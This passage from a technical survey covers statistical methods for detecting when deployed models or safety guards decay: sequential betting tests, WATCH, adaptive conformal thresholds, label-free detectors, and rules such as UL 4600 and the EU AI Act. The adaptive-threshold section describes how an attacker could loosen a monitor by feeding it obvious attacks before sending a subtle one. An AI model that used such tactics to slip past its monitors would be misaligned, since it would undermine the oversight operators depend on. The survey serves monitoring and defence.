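3. In use, calculate a lower bound *L* on the average failure rate so far, and update it as labels arrive.
4. Raise a decay alarm, which concerns the system as a whole, when *L* > *U* + *ε*.

If the average failure rate never exceeds the acceptable level, the probability of ever raising a decay alarm is at most a chosen value *δ*. The failure rate can be any measurable error rate, such as the share of audited failures that a guard missed.

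An imaginary series of bets shows how the bound *L* can hold at all times. Suppose an operator accepts a miss rate of 10%. A bettor starts with 1 coin and stakes part of the total on each labelled failure being a miss. A miss multiplies the total by 2.8, and a catch multiplies it by 0.8. At a miss rate of 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the bettor can't expect to gain. The chance of ever reaching 100 coins is then at most 1%, by Ville's inequality. Reaching 100 coins is therefore strong evidence that the miss rate is above 10%. *L* is the lowest miss rate that such bets have not yet ruled out.

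If the miss rate rises to 25%, the bettor's money typically grows by about 9% per failure and reaches 100 coins after about 51 failures, which takes about a year if audits find one real failure a week. A rise to 15% is harder to detect because the bettor would usually lose money with these stakes. With smaller stakes (multipliers of 1.45 and 0.95), the test would need about 380 failures.

Podkopaev and Ramdas use bets of this kind when the failure rate in use is constant, and a different bound when it drifts. They tested the method on blurred handwritten digits, shifted ones and ones overlaid with zigzags, and counted an increase of 10 percentage points in the error rate as harmful. Only shifting was consistently harmful, although the shifted digits look the least damaged to a person. A test for any change in the images could not have identified which changes were harmful.

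Averaging over the whole run can delay the alarm. Suppose *U* + *ε* is 17.5%, and the failure rate stays at 10% for 10,000 cases before jumping to 30%. The average then takes another 6,000 cases to reach 17.5%, and the alarm comes later still. Operators can avoid this by starting a new test at every case and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This weakens the guarantee, which then limits only how often false alarms occur on average. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that a related method has a shorter expected delay when the change is more harmful.

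Developers can also reduce the delay by adding machine-made labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach. Suppose a judge model marks 10% of 1,500 answers as wrong. On another 100 answers, it marks 11 as wrong and people mark 14. The judge's error rate is 3 points too low on these, so adding 3 points to the original 10% gives a corrected estimate of 13%. The corrected estimate is right on average however poor the judge is, although a poor judge makes it noisier. A detector that learns from its own uncorrected labels, like the one Piet and colleagues tested, lacks this safeguard against labeling errors.

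In one experiment, a small language model answered questions that became harder from step 200. Each step supplied one human label and 15 unlabelled questions. The average error rate passed the acceptable level at step 280. The test raised an alarm at about step 500 with machine labels and about step 530 without them, so machine labels shortened the delay by about 12%. The average alarm came at step 450 when the strongest judge supplied the machine labels and at step 509 when the weakest did. By default, these experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm over the whole run. Many operators would find that too high, but a stricter limit would lengthen the delays.

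### Telling mild shifts from severe ones

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) designed *WATCH* to adapt to mild changes and raise an alarm only when adapting fails. Their example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model may do as well as before or better if new patients are somewhat younger than earlier ones, but it may fail if they are much older than any in the training data or if a new microbe makes children severely ill.

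WATCH also uses bets, but on how unusual each case is. Once the true outcome is known, the method compares the model's error with its errors on a reference set. The *p-value* is the share of reference errors that are larger, with ties broken at random. As long as the cases are exchangeable, all p-values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The bettor multiplies the money by

1 + *b* × (*p* − 0.5),

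where *b* is −1, 0 or 1. Betting on small p-values means choosing *b* = −1. A p-value of 0.02 then multiplies the money by 1.48, and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. Twelve values of 0.02 in a row would turn 1 coin into more than 100. Statisticians call the bettor's money a *conformal martingale*, because on average it stays the same if nothing has changed.

WATCH adapts to a new mix of inputs by giving more weight to reference cases that resemble the new ones. Suppose the reference set is half young and half old patients, and 2% of the errors for young patients and 20% of those for old patients are larger than a new error. The unweighted p-value is 11%. If 90% of patients are now old, the weighted p-value is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.2%, so the error is weaker evidence of decay.

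A second martingale, which uses only the inputs, tells WATCH when to start reweighting and helps with diagnosis:

- If only the input martingale rises, the inputs have changed, but reweighting is enough.
- If both rise, the inputs have probably changed too much for reweighting to work.
- If only the main one rises, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has probably changed, as with the new microbe.

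Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH and an ordinary conformal martingale on photographs, some of which they had brightened. When the brightening was slight and more than half of the images were unchanged, the ordinary martingale raised an alarm but WATCH did not. When the brightening was strong and only 30% of the images were unchanged, both raised an alarm.

They also compared how quickly WATCH and the tests by Podkopaev and Ramdas detect a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. The table gives the average number of cases between the change and the alarm. The methods in the first two columns limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, while those in the last two limit only how often false alarms occur.

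| Data | WATCH | Podkopaev and Ramdas | WATCH, average limit | Podkopaev and Ramdas, average limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was much faster under the strict limit, but under the looser limit its advantage was small or absent on two of the three datasets. Podkopaev and Ramdas also let operators specify how large an increase in failures is acceptable, while a WATCH alarm means that the errors no longer fit the reference set, which can happen without an increase that large.

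Early versions of the work claimed that the weighted p-values are always independent if the weights are right, but a counterexample with three observations disproves this. The corrected theorem assumes that each new case may depend on which cases came before but not on their order. The error does not affect Prinster and colleagues' experiments, because the cases in them are independent. Attackers who choose each prompt in response to the last refusal would probably violate the theorem's assumption.

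### Adjusting the threshold after every failure

Instead of waiting for an alarm, an operator can adjust the monitor's threshold continually. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a rule for doing this with prediction sets, which are lists or ranges of likely answers. The same rule works for a monitor with a conformal threshold if a missed failure takes the place of a set that leaves out the true answer:

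*αₜ₊₁* = *αₜ* + *γ* × (*α* − *mₜ*).

Here *α* is the target miss rate, *αₜ* is the rate currently used to set the threshold, *γ* is the step size, and *mₜ* is 1 if the monitor missed failure *t* and 0 if the monitor caught it. Suppose the target is 10%, the calibration set has 999 failures, and *γ* is 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used. The threshold starts at the 100th lowest calibration score.

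1. The monitor catches a failure, so *αₜ* rises from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.1005. The threshold stays at the 100th score.
2. It misses the next one, so *αₜ* falls to 0.1005 + 0.005 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.0960. The threshold drops to the 96th score, and the monitor flags more cases.
3. It catches the next one, so *αₜ* rises to 0.0965. The threshold stays at the 96th score.

One miss lowers *αₜ* as much as nine catches raise it, which keeps the long-run miss rate at 10%. Gibbs and Candès prove this without any assumption about the data. If *αₜ* falls below 0, the monitor flags everything and cannot miss, so *αₜ* cannot fall below −0.005. Starting from 0.1, it can fall by at most 0.105 in total. Dividing this by the step size of 0.005 gives 21, so the number of misses among the first *T* failures can exceed *T*/10 by at most 21. Over 10,000 failures, the miss rate is at most 10.21%.

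This guarantee does not protect any particular period. After a sudden change, the monitor could miss the first 23 failures in a row before *αₜ* fell below 0, and each could be a crash or a working attack. Later periods can be worse because a long series of catches raises *αₜ*. If the operator uses attacks to update the threshold, an attacker could raise *αₜ* from 0.1 to 0.2 by sending 200 obvious ones that the monitor catches, then try a subtle one against the looser threshold. A monitor that alternated between flagging everything and flagging nothing could also meet the long-run target. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the usual conformal one because it holds only on average over the stream of data.

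A larger step size shortens the run of misses. With *γ* = 0.05, three misses from the starting point make the monitor flag everything, but the threshold then swings widely after each result. The small step size worked well in Gibbs and Candès's tests on share prices. Their ranges for the daily volatility of Fannie Mae, a US mortgage company, kept close to the target coverage over two-year windows during the 2008 financial crisis, while ranges from a fixed rule did not. However, the true volatility can be calculated every day, whereas the operator of a guard may wait weeks for an audited failure.

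### Estimating decay without labels

Some methods require no labels after release. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues train a second model to predict the first model's errors in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024). They choose a threshold that separates large errors from small ones on labelled data, then use a sequential test to detect whether more cases exceed it after release. The second model only has to rank cases roughly. In their experiments it explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, but after calibration it caught 40% to 90% of the large ones.

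The limit on false alarms holds only if low-error cases that the second model wrongly flags do not become more common in use. The method can also miss decay entirely if the second model classifies the new failures as safe. A guard's flag rate has the same weakness, because attacks that the guard cannot detect do not raise the rate.

In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) instead measure disagreement among a model's possible predictions. They train the model's last layer to produce a range of outputs, from which they draw many alternative sets of predictions. For each batch of inputs, they record the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the model's main predictions. An alarm sounds if this rate is in the top 10% of rates measured on familiar data.

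With batches of 50 cases, the method detected the loss of accuracy 99% of the time on tissue images from other hospitals, 74% on a new collection of everyday photographs and 69% on heart-disease records from other hospitals. With batches of 10, these rates fell to 89%, 40% and 38%. Results on the heart records varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points even for batches of 50. On a separate set of hospital records, the method rarely raised an alarm over several years in which accuracy hardly changed. Like any method based on disagreement, it can fail when the alternatives all make the same mistake, as the five camera networks in the taxiing study did.

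*Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (Koebler, Decker and colleagues, 2025) combines both approaches for gradual changes. The method estimates accuracy without labels, calculates how uncertain the estimate is, and uses that uncertainty to choose which cases people should label. This is a sensible compromise for a small audit budget, because unlabelled data alone cannot rule out that the correct answers have changed.

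### Does a change in the inputs predict lost accuracy?

Medical imaging provides some of the best field evidence. Kore and colleagues studied a classifier for 14 conditions, using 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group between 2016 and 2020. They compared recent X-rays with earlier ones, using both the images and the classifier's outputs. The comparison detected the first wave of COVID-19 after a delay, but the classifier's average AUROC hardly changed.

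The classifier may still have been affected, because false alarms and misses can change a lot while AUROC stays the same. When the researchers artificially changed the mix of hospital sites, average scores changed by less than 3%, but scores for individual conditions changed more. The labels also came from a program that read the radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that a change in patients can make such labels less accurate.

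Drift detection needed many images, and its sensitivity varied with the kind of change in patients. With 4,000 images in each group, it detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but detected an increase in those over 65 only when it reached 30%. With 500 images, it missed even large increases in the share of men. A small clinic might take months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

*An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* reports a different result for X-rays that show the position of feeding tubes. AUROC fell in every test with a sudden change of equipment manufacturer, patient age or hospital department, and a drift test detected these changes. The researchers chose abrupt changes that were likely to matter, so the study does not show how often an ordinary drift alarm signals a loss of accuracy.

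Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) separated the two questions in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* They applied 30 changes, such as blur, noise and rotation, to chest X-rays and ran two classifiers on the altered images. A drift test on the classifiers' internal activations raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and a test on their outputs did so in 52%. They also altered the activations directly, but only in directions that have no effect on the classifiers' final layer, so the outputs and accuracy stayed the same. The activation test still raised an alarm all six times.

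The best signal for predicting harm depended on how the researchers measured harm. For the Brier score, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from the true outcomes, the change in the average predicted probability worked best, with a typical error less than half that of guessing the average harm. For losses in AUROC, that signal did worse than guessing the average, and a signal based on the activations did best. Both classifiers had performed below the standard the researchers set in advance, but activations also changed without any harm in two better classifiers. The researchers tested only artificial changes, so the alarm rates may not apply to a real hospital.

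The evidence supports using an input-drift alarm as a reason for a larger audit, as Kore and colleagues suggest when labels are expensive, but not retraining or shutting down a system because of the alarm alone. A lack of drift is also not a reason to stop auditing, since the correct answers can change while the inputs look the same.

### What rules require after a change

Someone has to decide in advance how large a drop in performance calls for action. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) defines degradation as measured performance falling below its value on the validation data by more than a chosen margin. Safety standards and laws differ on whether they require such a margin and on who chooses it.

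UL 4600, a safety standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, comes closest to requiring a measurable trigger for retesting. Developers must write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is safe. They attach *safety performance indicators* to its claims and set a threshold for each indicator. If an indicator crosses its threshold in use, the claim no longer holds as written, and the developer has to respond. For a claim that a monitor misses at most 5% of failures, the indicator could be the miss rate found in audits. The standard lets developers choose the numbers.

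ISO 21448 covers hazards in road vehicles that arise without any malfunction, for example when low sun interferes with a camera that is working as designed. It requires manufacturers to monitor vehicles in the field and reassess the risk when they discover a new hazard. It does not set a general failure rate at which a manufacturer must retest a monitor.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers submit a *predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, what results the changed device must achieve, and what risks the changes carry. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The required results are measurable, but they apply only to planned changes to the device, so the manufacturer needs separate monitoring to notice a change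 in the patients.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's life, following a written monitoring plan. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. Changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial. The Act sets no numerical limit on how far performance may decay. Its duties for high-risk systems, which were postponed in July 2026, begin on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

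Anthropic's pause on general releases applies only to new models, but a guard on a model already in use can decay without any release. To set a measurable trigger for retesting such a guard, an operator can borrow UL 4600's approach by stating the highest acceptable miss rate, auditing flagged and unflagged cases, and applying a sequential test to the results.
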